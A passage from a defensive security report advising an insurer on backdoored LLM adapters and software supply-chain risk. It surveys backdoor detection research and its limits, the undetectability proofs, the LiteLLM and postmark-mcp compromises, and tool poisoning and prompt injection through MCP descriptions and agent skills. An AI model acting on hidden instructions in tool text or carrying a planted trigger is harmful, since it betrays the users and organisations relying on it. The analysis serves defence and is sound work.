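### Benchmarks and red-teaming

Benchmarks measure general ability, which a competent attacker leaves intact. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models and compared them with clean models that were otherwise fine-tuned the same way. Average scores on four common benchmarks differed by no more than roughly 2.5%. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, shifted by up to 10% for some attacks. Such a shift could be a warning sign, but someone who downloads a model rarely has the matching clean one to compare it with.

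Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. A team might send the model thousands of varied prompts and look for bad answers. Suppose that one prompt in a million contains the trigger, and that the trigger always works. The chance of finding it with 10,000 random tests is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995, or about 1%

To have a 95% chance, the team needs enough tests to bring the chance of missing it down to 5%:

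(1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 2,996,000

Three million tests at one per second would take about 35 days, and a program would have to recognise the bad answer. The one-in-a-million figure is also optimistic. If the trigger is a particular sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences. A fraudster who already knows the phrase does not have to search for it and can write it on a claim form.

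A public puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street gives some idea of the difficulty. The firm offered three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3 and their weights, with 671 billion parameters in each model. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* lists random prompting first among the approaches that "didn't quite work".

A backdoor is easier to find if it also responds to imperfect versions of its trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that random subsets of the tokens in a five-token trigger often worked. In the smallest model they tried, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. But they warn that an attacker could train a model further to ignore imperfect triggers.

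### Comparing a model with its original

If a model is supposed to be an exact copy, comparing hashes is enough to check it. If the hashes differ, the team can subtract one set of weights from the other. An edit like PoisonGPT's would stand out because it leaves nearly all the weights unchanged. Legitimate fine-tuning also changes weights, so for an adapter, a difference alone isn't evidence of tampering, and the team needs to find out how it affects the model's behaviour.

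In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) compare a suspect model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, with those of a second model that they assume is clean. They first train the second model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts almost certainly lack the trigger, the second model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on new prompts and look for those where the activations differ most.

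One test model had a backdoor that made it quote Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user enthusiastically praised the series. Prompts that triggered the backdoor produced very large differences, and similar prompts produced smaller but noticeable ones, so an investigator would know where to look. For all eight backdoors tested, the relevant groups of prompts ranked well above chance.

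The method requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, which makes it attractive for the insurer's problem. But the researchers added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers to the collection by hand, arguing that any large collection would contain some. That is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter, but much less so for an obscure phrase on a claim form. The method also only ranks prompts, and some prompt will rank highest even in a clean model, so somebody still has to decide whether the highest-ranked prompts are suspicious.

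### Searching for the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different settings, and some of the resulting text resembles the poisoned examples.
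2. It looks for pieces of text that recur across these outputs.
3. It puts each piece in front of a few simple questions and measures three effects. A trigger tends to make the model process the trigger almost separately from the question, to make its output more predictable, and to move its answer away from the usual one.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

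In the researchers' tests, the scanner identified 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed hostile sentence after the trigger, including 10 of the 12 based on Llama 3.1 8B, which is the same size as the insurer's model. It also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code. On the fixed-sentence models, it outperformed two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan, in every model family where the researchers could compare them.

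None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm, but 13 is a small number. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13:

0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055

Step 4 is the weak point for the insurer. The search needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but the final decision needs a way to score it. The researchers scored the hostile sentence by measuring how alike the answers to different questions became, and scored insecure code with a program that detects security flaws. An adapter that rejects claims with fluent, varied reasons might score low on both, so the insurer would have to write its own score, such as the change in the share of test claims that the assistant recommends rejecting. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best on fixed responses and advises using it as one component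 of a wider defence.

A team that knows which behaviour it fears can test candidate triggers directly. Hughes and colleagues inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into some 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. The researchers had added it to the list themselves, so the experiment shows only that a tester can recognise a trigger that is already among the candidates. Testing every pair of tokens from the same list would mean about 576 million candidates. Methods that use the model's gradients to search for a trigger never recovered the real one. They found other strings that made the model misbehave, but such searches often find these in clean models too.

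Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find, because there is no exact string to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to conditions such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. An attacker who wanted to harm the insurer would have good reason to choose this kind of trigger, such as a claim that mentions a particular repair company.

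### Reading activations and adapter weights

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who trained probes on prompts that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The probes distinguished triggered inputs from normal ones with an AUROC above 99%, meaning they gave a randomly chosen triggered input a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%.

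That result concerns detecting a backdoor as it activates. It does not help a team decide whether a file contains one, because the probe has nothing to detect without a triggered input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) draws the same distinction and cautions that the signal may not carry over to another family of models or to a backdoor trained to evade the probe. For the insurer, a probe would be most useful after launch, to send unusual claims to more experienced staff.

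Detecting a hidden behaviour does not necessarily make it possible to remove it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied triggers that made models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Internal features separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, but those features did not always control the switch.

*LoRAScan* (2026) monitors an adapter at run time, at a few of the points where it connects to the base model, and rejects inputs that cause a spike there. Merging the adapter into the base model can dilute this signal, which is a reason to keep the adapter as a separate file.

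Adapters can also be tested without running the model. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, found that a backdoor tends to concentrate an adapter's changes in a few directions, while honest training spreads them out. They trained a classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three base models, and it made no mistakes on new adapters. However, the new poisoned adapters used the same two triggers as the training set, and the researchers assumed that the attacker was not trying to evade the test.

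Lelle got equally good results with a different test of the weights on his 1.5-billion-parameter model, with an AUROC of 100%. On a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, the AUROC fell to 65%, not far above guessing. He also tested behaviour by putting varied phrases in front of prompts and looking for any that changed the answers unusually often. This test worked on the larger model without adjustment, but it depends on the choice of phrases, and one of its two measures failed completely with a different trigger made of common English words.

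| Test | Models tested | Detected | False alarms | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger recovery (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | 47 backdoored models, 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 with a fixed response; 5 of 6 with insecure code | None on 13 clean models | The weights, and a score for the behaviour |
| Ranking candidate triggers (Hughes and colleagues) | Six base models, 1 to 70 billion parameters | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | Many on models that are easy to mislead | A list that includes the trigger, and knowledge of the behaviour |
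| Phrases in front of prompts (Lelle) | 34 adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model | 83–87% when no phrase resembled the trigger | None at that setting | The adapter, its base model and suitable phrases |
| Adapter weights (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | 50 poisoned and 50 clean adapters for each of three models, 2 to 3 billion parameters | All 150 | None on 150 | The adapter file, and hundreds of labelled adapters for the same base |
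| Run-time monitoring of an adapter (*LoRAScan*) | A standard set of models, attacks and tasks | 98.49% of attack inputs | No significant effect on clean inputs | Access to activations while the model runs |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because each team chose its own backdoors. Most of these backdoors are cruder than anything a careful attacker would use against an insurer.

### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

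Better tests may raise these figures, but cryptographers have proved that some backdoors would escape any practical test. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a client who pays a dishonest contractor to train a classifier. Their two results depend on how much of the model the client can see.

A client with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. In that case, the contractor can use a digital signature scheme to add a backdoor to any model. The altered model checks whether the input contains a valid signature and, if it does, gives the answer the contractor wants. The client would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof therefore assumes that forging signatures is infeasible, as does most of the internet's security.

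A client with white-box access can inspect the whole model and might spot an added signature check. The second result describes a backdoor that needs no such check, but it covers only certain methods that learn over random features. These methods fill the first part of the model with random numbers, leave them fixed and train only the later part. A contractor who secretly chooses those numbers in a special way can plant a backdoor that the client cannot detect even with the weights and the training data. This proof also assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer.

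The first result applies to language models in principle, since their makers could add such a check too. If the insurer cannot inspect a model, it can therefore never rule out a backdoor just by asking the model questions. Developers train large language models by adjusting the weights throughout the model, a process the second result does not describe. That result neither proves nor rules out that someone could hide a backdoor from every inspection of an 8-billion-parameter model.

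Kaneko (2026), however, argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that attackers who poison data cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. His argument covers attacks in which information about the trigger enters only through the labels on the training examples. If the attacker can train a model to recognise the trigger from a given number of examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. A trigger rule that is too hard for this defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install. In his experiments with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, both attacker and defender succeeded with an easy secret rule and failed with a cryptographically hard one.

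Kaneko's proof is more useful after an attack than before one, because it assumes the defender already has examples of triggered inputs. Kaneko notes that the proof is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists. It also doesn't cover attackers who write a secret directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024.

The more practical reply is that ordinary training leaves traces that a cryptographic construction would not, such as the memorised examples that Microsoft's scanner uses. These traces vary, however, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorised examples in their own backdoored model.

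Attackers can also try to suppress the traces, though this usually makes the backdoor less effective. Hughes and colleagues trained models to stay close to the original on ordinary inputs while still responding to a trigger. Backdoors that removed a model's refusals mostly stopped working, with average success falling from about 39% to 9%. Backdoors that gave answers a hostile tone still worked 79% to 93% of the time in two of the smaller models. A subtle bias in claims decisions may be closer to a change in tone, so the insurer should not assume that hiding a backdoor will stop it from working.

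### Whether to accept the adapter

A clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor by an amount that depends on the test. Suppose the team believes, before testing, that 2% of adapters from unknown makers have one. It uses a test that catches 83% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability is:

(0.02 × 0.17) ÷ (0.02 × 0.17 + 0.98) ≈ 0.0035, or 0.35%

If the test cannot detect the kind of backdoor the attacker used, the probability stays at 2%. The calculation is reliable only if the attacker's backdoor resembles the ones in the research.

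No current test can show that a model has no backdoor. A reviewer can therefore write only that a named test found no backdoor of the kinds it can detect. The report should list those kinds, with the published detection rate for each. It should also give the hashes of the tested files and confirm that the test ran at the precision the insurer will use.

On this evidence, the insurer should decline the third party's adapter. The team doesn't know what data its maker trained it on, and the available tests are poorly suited to this case. The most accurate test of adapter weights covers only models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, and the insurer would have to train hundreds of adapters to calibrate it for its own model. Microsoft's scanner suits a model of this size, but it is best at detecting fixed responses, and a fraudster would more likely want a biased decision.

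The insurer could instead fine-tune the base model directly on its own 20,000 examples, which it has already checked, and compare the result with the adapter on private test claims. If the adapter performs much better, the insurer can ask the adapter's maker for the training data, check a sample and train a new adapter itself. If the maker refuses, the insurer should accept somewhat weaker performance.

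The same tests cannot rule out a backdoor in the base model either, but the insurer cannot afford to train its own. It can choose a model from an established developer, run a trigger scanner with a score based on claims decisions, and look for unexplained differences between groups of similar claims. Because these checks could still miss a backdoor, staff should continue to make every final decision.

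## Installing and updating software libraries

The insurer needs libraries to load whichever model it chooses, read PDF files and pass requests to the hosted fallback. An altered library can run code without waiting for a trigger, and each update could install an altered version.

### How Python chooses libraries and runs their code

A Python project usually has a text file listing the libraries it needs. Python's standard installer, pip, fetches each one from PyPI and then fetches whatever those libraries need. Each entry can give an exact version, a range of versions or just a name. Without an exact version, a fresh installation normally gets the newest release that the list allows. A lock file avoids this by recording the exact version of every library, including those needed only by other libraries.

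A library's code can run at three points:

1. **During installation.** If a library arrives as source code, pip runs its build script. If it arrives as a wheel, a ready-made archive, pip only copies the files.
2. **When Python starts.** Python reads files ending in `.pth` in the folder of installed libraries. Most of them only say where to find more code, but Python executes any line that begins with `import`. It also runs a file called `sitecustomize.py` if it finds one.
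3. **When a program imports the library.** This is the point at which most people expect the code to run.

Start-up files affect every Python program in the same environment, including pip and programs that never use the library. A team that uses pip to look for a malicious library may therefore trigger the library's code again.

### Why attackers choose AI libraries

AI applications tend to hold keys for paid models and credentials for cloud accounts, and many run on expensive GPUs. A thief can sell the keys or use the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, as in the Ultralytics attack. Running AI models at a victim's expense is common enough to have a name, LLMjacking.

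LiteLLM is a popular open-source model gateway, so it often holds several provider keys at once. Researchers at the security company Sonatype, quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), said that an attacker who compromises LiteLLM can steal these keys without breaking into the providers. Security scanners are attractive targets for a similar reason. Endor Labs, cited in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, said they run in places that are likely to contain valuable credentials.

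### The first LiteLLM attack

In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP used Trivy, a free security scanner from Aqua Security, to reach LiteLLM. Aqua had not replaced all its credentials at once after an earlier breach. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) describes how the group altered Trivy on 19 March to steal credentials from the machines it ran on. The attackers also moved existing version labels to the malicious code, so a project set to use one of those versions could receive the altered code instead.

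LiteLLM ran the scanner Trivy in its release pipeline, the automated system that tests, builds and publishes its software. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame three weaknesses in their company's pipeline. The pipeline did not pin Trivy to one version, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived publishing credentials. Trivy needed only to read code, but this setup also let it read the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI.

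This explanation is in some doubt. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the pipeline installed a clean version of Trivy in every sampled run between 19 and 24 March. BoostSecurity found no direct proof of how the attackers got the token, though they were clearly able to publish.

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7, followed 13 minutes later by 1.82.8. They hid the first version's malicious code in the file that runs the gateway, so it ran when a program imported that part of LiteLLM. The second version added a `.pth` file that ran the code whenever Python started. Both versions collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to the attackers. Both also installed a program that checked for new instructions every five minutes. If they found the right credentials, they tried to spread to every machine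 in a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers that run containers together.

Callum McMahon at FutureSearch noticed the attack because the malware had a bug. He was testing a plugin for a code editor, and the plugin had installed LiteLLM without his asking. The `.pth` file started another copy of Python, which read the same file and started another, until his computer ran out of memory. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* calls this luck, since better-written malware could have gone on stealing secrets unnoticed.

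The attackers tried to bury his public warning. According to Snyk, they posted 88 comments from 73 accounts in 102 seconds, then used a LiteLLM maintainer's account to close the discussion.

Pinning an earlier version protected people from the malicious LiteLLM releases, including users of LiteLLM's official Docker images, whose build files specified exact versions, and of the coding assistant Aider, which had also pinned one. Pip would have rejected both malicious files if given a hash recorded for version 1.82.6. Snyk is right that pip's hash check would have accepted 1.82.8, but only if the user had taken the hash from that malicious release.

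### Forty minutes or three hours

Dholakia and Jaff say that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, which blocks downloads. Snyk puts the quarantine at about 13:38 UTC, or roughly three hours after the first upload. At 3.4 million downloads a day, the two periods give these upper bounds:

3,400,000 × 40 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 94,000 downloads

3,400,000 × 3 ÷ 24 = 425,000 downloads

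The shorter period seems more likely, because LiteLLM's staff dealt with PyPI directly and HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) puts the quarantine at about 11:25, 46 minutes after the first upload and 33 after the second. However, none of these accounts cites PyPI's own records. A team checking whether it installed the malware should search the full three hours, because the longer search takes only a little extra time.

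Both bounds include every download during the period, although many were of earlier, pinned versions without the malicious code. Like the download counts for models, they also include repeat and automated downloads. They are still useful for checking other claims. TechRadar's *Top LLM PyPl package compromised to steal user details* repeats an estimate of up to 500,000 people, which is more than the number of downloads in even the longer period.

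Estimates of the damage came in August. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports an estimate by the security company CloudSEK that the attack affected about 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 automated pipelines. Another company, Hudson Rock, linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains. The organisation and domain counts are close, but a company's domain can appear in stolen data even if no attacker entered its systems. CloudSEK describes its numbers as reconstructed exposure that needs independent verification.

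The figure of 430,000 pipelines is especially uncertain. SC Media reports that the exposure lasted 40 minutes, and that many pipelines could not each have downloaded the package from PyPI in that time. Some could have received it from a company's internal copy, or CloudSEK may have counted pipelines that could be accessed with the stolen credentials.

### The second LiteLLM attack

LiteLLM rebuilt its release pipeline after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists signed container images and Trusted Publishing, a PyPI feature that replaces a stored publishing token with one that expires within minutes. Only one account, tied to a specific office laptop, could publish a release. On 21 October the pipeline still built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

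The cause was a mistake made five months earlier, on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. The file included the master key to an experimental platform for running AI agents. The company noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*).

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) describes the next steps in the attack, drawing on LiteLLM's analysis. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the platform and take a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. That token gave access to all of LiteLLM's repositories, and the attacker used it to steal similar tokens from two engineers.

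In the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed its rule about the office laptop so that two engineers could release bug fixes every day. The attacker met the requirement for two accounts by triggering the release with one engineer's token and approving it with the other's.

The altered pipeline took its source code from a lookalike repository, Berri-AI/litellm, whose name differs from the real one only by a hyphen. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the malicious package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. Official Docker images, including the one labelled "latest", carried the same malware until 14:20, so Docker users who had avoided the March attack were now at risk if they used that label. The malware again ran whenever Python started. It looked for cloud credentials and the login files of AI coding tools, and tried to read the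 provider keys in the gateway's database.

The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads and saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within hours, to find out which AI models they could use. Another company, Socket, put LiteLLM's normal traffic at about 23 million downloads a week. For the 104 minutes on PyPI, the same method as before gives:

23,000,000 ÷ 7 × 104 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 237,000 downloads

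Wiz's count was about a fifth of this upper bound. The share in March may have been higher, since the first attack probably persuaded some users to pin their versions.

The March repairs mostly addressed the theft of publishing tokens. Trusted Publishing left no long-lived PyPI token to steal, but the attacker took over accounts that could trigger the publishing pipeline. As with SolarWinds, the supplier's valid signature did not protect users either. Better handling of the key leaked in May would have blocked this route. The laptop rule might also have blocked the release, although an attacker with the owner's access could perhaps have changed the rule.

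On the day of the attack, LiteLLM suspected that the cause was a recently patched flaw and tokens that had leaked into its logs. Two days later it corrected this explanation and said that some of its earlier statements were inaccurate. Anyone using an incident report to decide what to fix should check for a later version.

### Lookalike, invented and vulnerable packages

An attacker can also get a malicious library installed without breaking into any supplier. In December 2022, test versions of PyTorch depended on a library called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept in its own package store. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public package store. When users installed a test version on Linux, pip looked in both stores and chose the malicious package, which collected files and keys from their computers. PyTorch renamed its library and reserved the old name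 on PyPI. The insurer faces the same risk if it gives an internal library a name that nobody has registered publicly.

AI coding assistants create another opening when they recommend libraries that do not exist. An attacker can register an invented name and wait for someone to follow the recommendation. In a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. When they repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten repetitions, which makes them easier for an attacker to predict.

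Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may have quite different rates. An assistant that searches PyPI before answering should invent fewer names, but searching doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name. A developer should check who publishes an unfamiliar library, how long it has existed and whether the project it is supposedly part of links to it.

Some libraries are dangerous even when no one has tampered with them. Ray, which spreads AI work across many computers, long accepted jobs without a password from anyone who could reach it over the network. Its maker, Anyscale, considered this a design choice because it expected users to run Ray on a protected network. In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had spent months using exposed Ray servers to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. In 2025, vLLM, a popular program for serving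 models, had a flaw in an optional feature for sharing data between servers. The feature accepted pickle data over an unprotected connection, so anyone who could reach it could run commands, much as a malicious model file can.

Gateways have such flaws too. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* (2026) describes a series that let an ordinary user become an administrator, run code on the server and obtain every provider key. The insurer needs to install fixes for flaws like these promptly and keep the servers off the public internet. Keeping them off the internet matters more for Ray, which had no patch while its maker regarded the missing password as intentional.

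### What the main controls cost

The insurer can use the first three controls in the table. The fourth is mainly for library publishers, though the insurer can use it for its own packages.

| Control | Main cost | Effect on the LiteLLM attacks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning every library by hash | Staff must review and record each update | Stopped both for anyone already pinned to a clean version | A malicious version that staff pin themselves; old flaws that remain |
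| Private mirror, an internal store of approved packages | A server to maintain and someone to approve packages | Stopped both if staff had not approved the new versions | Anything copied automatically; malware kept after PyPI has removed it |
| Waiting some days before taking a release | Later features and fixes | Stopped both, even with a one-day wait | Malware that stays hidden for longer than the wait |
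| Short-lived publishing credentials | Changes to the release pipeline | Would have left no lasting PyPI token to steal in March; already in use in October | An attacker who controls the pipeline |

Pinning takes the least work to set up, because ordinary tools can produce a lock file with hashes in minutes. Most of the work comes later, when the team has to review updates. If the assistant uses 80 libraries and each has a new version every two months, the team has 40 updates a month to consider. Teams that stop reviewing them end up with the old vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues found in language-model projects.

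The team also has to pin the tools that build and test the assistant, as LiteLLM's experience with Trivy suggests. Pinning them to a version label isn't enough, since TeamPCP moved Trivy's labels to different code. For the same reason, the insurer should request container images by hash instead of by a label such as "latest".

A private mirror takes more work, but it also helps guard against packages with lookalike or invented names. If pip can use only the mirror, it cannot install a public package that nobody at the insurer has approved. This protection disappears if the mirror automatically fetches missing packages from PyPI, as many are set up to do for convenience.

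Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. OpenNET's *В ходе атаки GhostAction скомпрометировано 817 репозиториев на GitHub* describes a campaign in September 2025 that stole 3,325 secrets from 817 repositories. One of the secrets was the PyPI token for FastUUID, a library that LiteLLM uses. The researchers who found the theft raised the alarm before anyone had used the token to publish a malicious version, but if the token had expired within minutes, preventing such a release would not have depended on how quickly they acted.

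### Testing a seven-day wait

Suppose the insurer installs a new version only after it has been public for seven days. The first malicious LiteLLM version appeared on 24 March and PyPI removed it that day, but the rule would not have allowed it until 31 March. In October, the rule would have allowed version 1.107.0 on the 28th, a week after its removal. A one-day wait would also have been enough in both cases, whether the March exposure lasted 40 minutes or three hours.

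The waiting rule would not have stopped the XZ Utils attack, because the first malicious version had been public for 34 days when Freund revealed the hidden code. A wait long enough to stop that attack would delay every routine update by more than a month.

Waiting should retain much of its value even if most companies do it, because it gives security companies time to examine new packages. They do this as packages appear on PyPI, and they do not need to use the packages in their own products. Users who install new versions immediately can also find malware, as McMahon did with the March malware. Without the security companies' checks, attackers might go undetected until the seventh day if every user waited.

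Urgent fixes are the main difficulty. On 29 April 2026, LiteLLM announced a flaw in the part of the gateway that checks users' keys, which could let an attacker send commands to its database. According to LiteLLM, the flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, and version 1.83.7 fixed it. A LiteLLM post about another flaw, dated 21 April, already mentions 1.83.7, so that version was probably at least eight days old when the announcement came out, and the insurer could have installed it at once without breaking its rule. A 14-day rule could have left the gateway exposed for up to six more days.

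A supplier that publishes the fix and the warning on the same day gives its users no such head start. A strict seven-day rule would then leave the insurer with a publicly known flaw for a week. LiteLLM argues that AI agents have made this more dangerous, because they can quickly work out from a public patch how to exploit the flaw. In November 2026 it opened a private registry that gives organisations fixes for the most serious flaws before it publishes them. Users without access will learn of those flaws later.

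The insurer therefore needs an exception to its waiting rule, with conditions agreed in advance. When an urgent fix appears, the team first checks whether the flaw affects its version and whether an outsider could reach it. Blocking outside access to the gateway may make it safe to wait. If it doesn't, an engineer downloads the new version without installing it and compares its files with the project's public source code. In both LiteLLM attacks, the package contained malicious code that was not in the official source. A new `.pth` file would be an obvious warning, though compiled code is much harder to compare. A second employee then approves the update from a separate device, so that one stolen login is not enough to get it installed.

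The team can also ask whether it needs each library at all. In May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including version 2.4.6 of the AI company Mistral's Python library. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly rather than through that library. The insurer sends its extra requests to only one hosted model, so it could also call that model directly and remove the gateway. It would have to write and maintain a little code to handle errors and retries, but it would no longer depend on the dozens of libraries the gateway requires.

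## Connecting plugins, tool servers and agent skills

The insurer may be able to remove its gateway, but the assistant still needs a tool server to send email. That server is a program with its own libraries, so the team should pin its version and review its updates, as it does for any library. The server also supplies text that the model reads and may follow as instructions.

### How a model uses someone else's tool

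Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which works roughly like this:

1. The application asks the server which tools it offers. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts.
2. The application adds this list to the model's context, the text that the model reads before it answers.
3. When the model needs a tool, it writes a request, such as a call to `send_email` with an address and a message.
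4. The application passes the request to the server, sometimes after asking a person to approve it.
5. The server carries out the request using a credential, such as the one for the claims mailbox. Its reply also enters the model's context.

Whoever supplies the server can therefore attack through its code or its text. Malicious code can misuse the credential in step 5 even if the model's request was sensible. Text in a tool description can also lead the model to make a harmful request, which is then carried out by code that is not itself malicious. The model reads every description in the list, including those of tools it never uses, so a malicious description for a calculator tool could change how the assistant sends email.

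An agent skill is a folder containing instructions, usually in a file called SKILL.md, and often scripts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Not Mention This to the User* that these scripts run on the user's computer with all the user's permissions. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, nothing separates a skill from the agent's accounts, so a malicious skill can act through any service where the agent is logged in.

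### Four attacks, and where prompt injection begins

In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. For example, a currency converter's description could include an instruction to read a file of passwords before each conversion without mentioning it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, notes that an agent cannot distinguish a server offering such a tool from a legitimate one.

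A rug pull is a harmful change to a tool that someone has already approved. The change may be to the tool's code, its description or the address the application connects to.

An attacker can also imitate the name of a trusted tool. If an application has two servers that both offer `send_email`, the model may send its request to the wrong one. With skills, attackers have most often added a false setup step to the instructions, asking the user to install malware presented as a "helper" program.

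OWASP covers these attacks in its entry ASI04. They are supply-chain attacks only when they arrive through a component.

| Attack | Supply-chain attack | Ordinary prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | They are in the tool's description | They are in a customer's email that an honest tool fetches |
| Change after approval | The publisher, or someone using the publisher's account, alters the tool | The tool stays the same, but a stranger's text changes how the model uses it |
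| Imitated name | The team connects the imitation by mistake | A planted message persuades the model to choose the wrong one of two honest tools |
| Malicious setup steps | They come with the skill | The agent reads them on a web page during its work |

An attack can begin as prompt injection and become a supply-chain attack, for example when a planted email causes an agent to install a malicious skill.

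### The email server that copied its users' mail

Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' software, publishes an official MCP server on GitHub. In September 2025 a developer using the name phanpak copied its code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. The security company Koi reports that the first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put the developer's address in the blind-copy (BCC) field of every message.

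The model could not detect the extra recipient because the server added it after receiving an ordinary email request and returned an ordinary confirmation. The developer deleted the package from npm when Koi contacted him, but installed copies continued to send him mail.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the package's first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. It apparently turned malicious in two days, although Koi warned that a tool can be legitimate for months first. The package's short history was a warning sign, but the developer used his real name and had many genuine projects on GitHub.

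Koi's estimate of the damage began with 1,500 downloads a week. It guessed that a fifth were in active use, which it treated as 300 organisations, each sending 10 to 50 emails a day:

300 × 10 = 3,000 emails a day

300 × 50 = 15,000 emails a day

Paubox, a company that sells secure email, reports 1,643 downloads in total. That is consistent with Koi's weekly figure if the package was available for little more than a week, but not if people kept downloading it at that rate for months.

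The insurer's seven-day wait might not have helped, because it would have ended on 24 September. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, appeared on 26 September. A comparison with Postmark's own code would have exposed the extra line.

### Why the ClawHub counts differ

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that people run on their own computers, where it can read files and run commands. Users can add skills from its official marketplace, ClawHub. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. According to *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the response team of a Chinese security company, the first malicious skill appeared on 27 January. On 31 January, seven attackers published 386 malicious skills.

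Most of these skills relied on false setup steps. A skill for summarising YouTube videos, for example, might have hundreds of lines of plausible documentation and a "Prerequisites" section that listed another program to install. Mac users who followed the steps installed Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers made little effort to hide the malicious commands, many of which OpenSourceMalware found in plain text in the first paragraph of SKILL.md.

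Three security companies published different totals. The Hacker News (2026) reports Koi's count, and VPN Central's *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools* gives Acronis's breakdown.

| Who counted | Total | From hightower6eu | From sakaen736jih |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 341 of 2,857 skills | Not given | Not given |
| Acronis | 575 skills from 13 accounts | 334 | 199 |
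| Antiy CERT | 1,184 packages from 12 accounts, up to 5 February | 677 | 390 |

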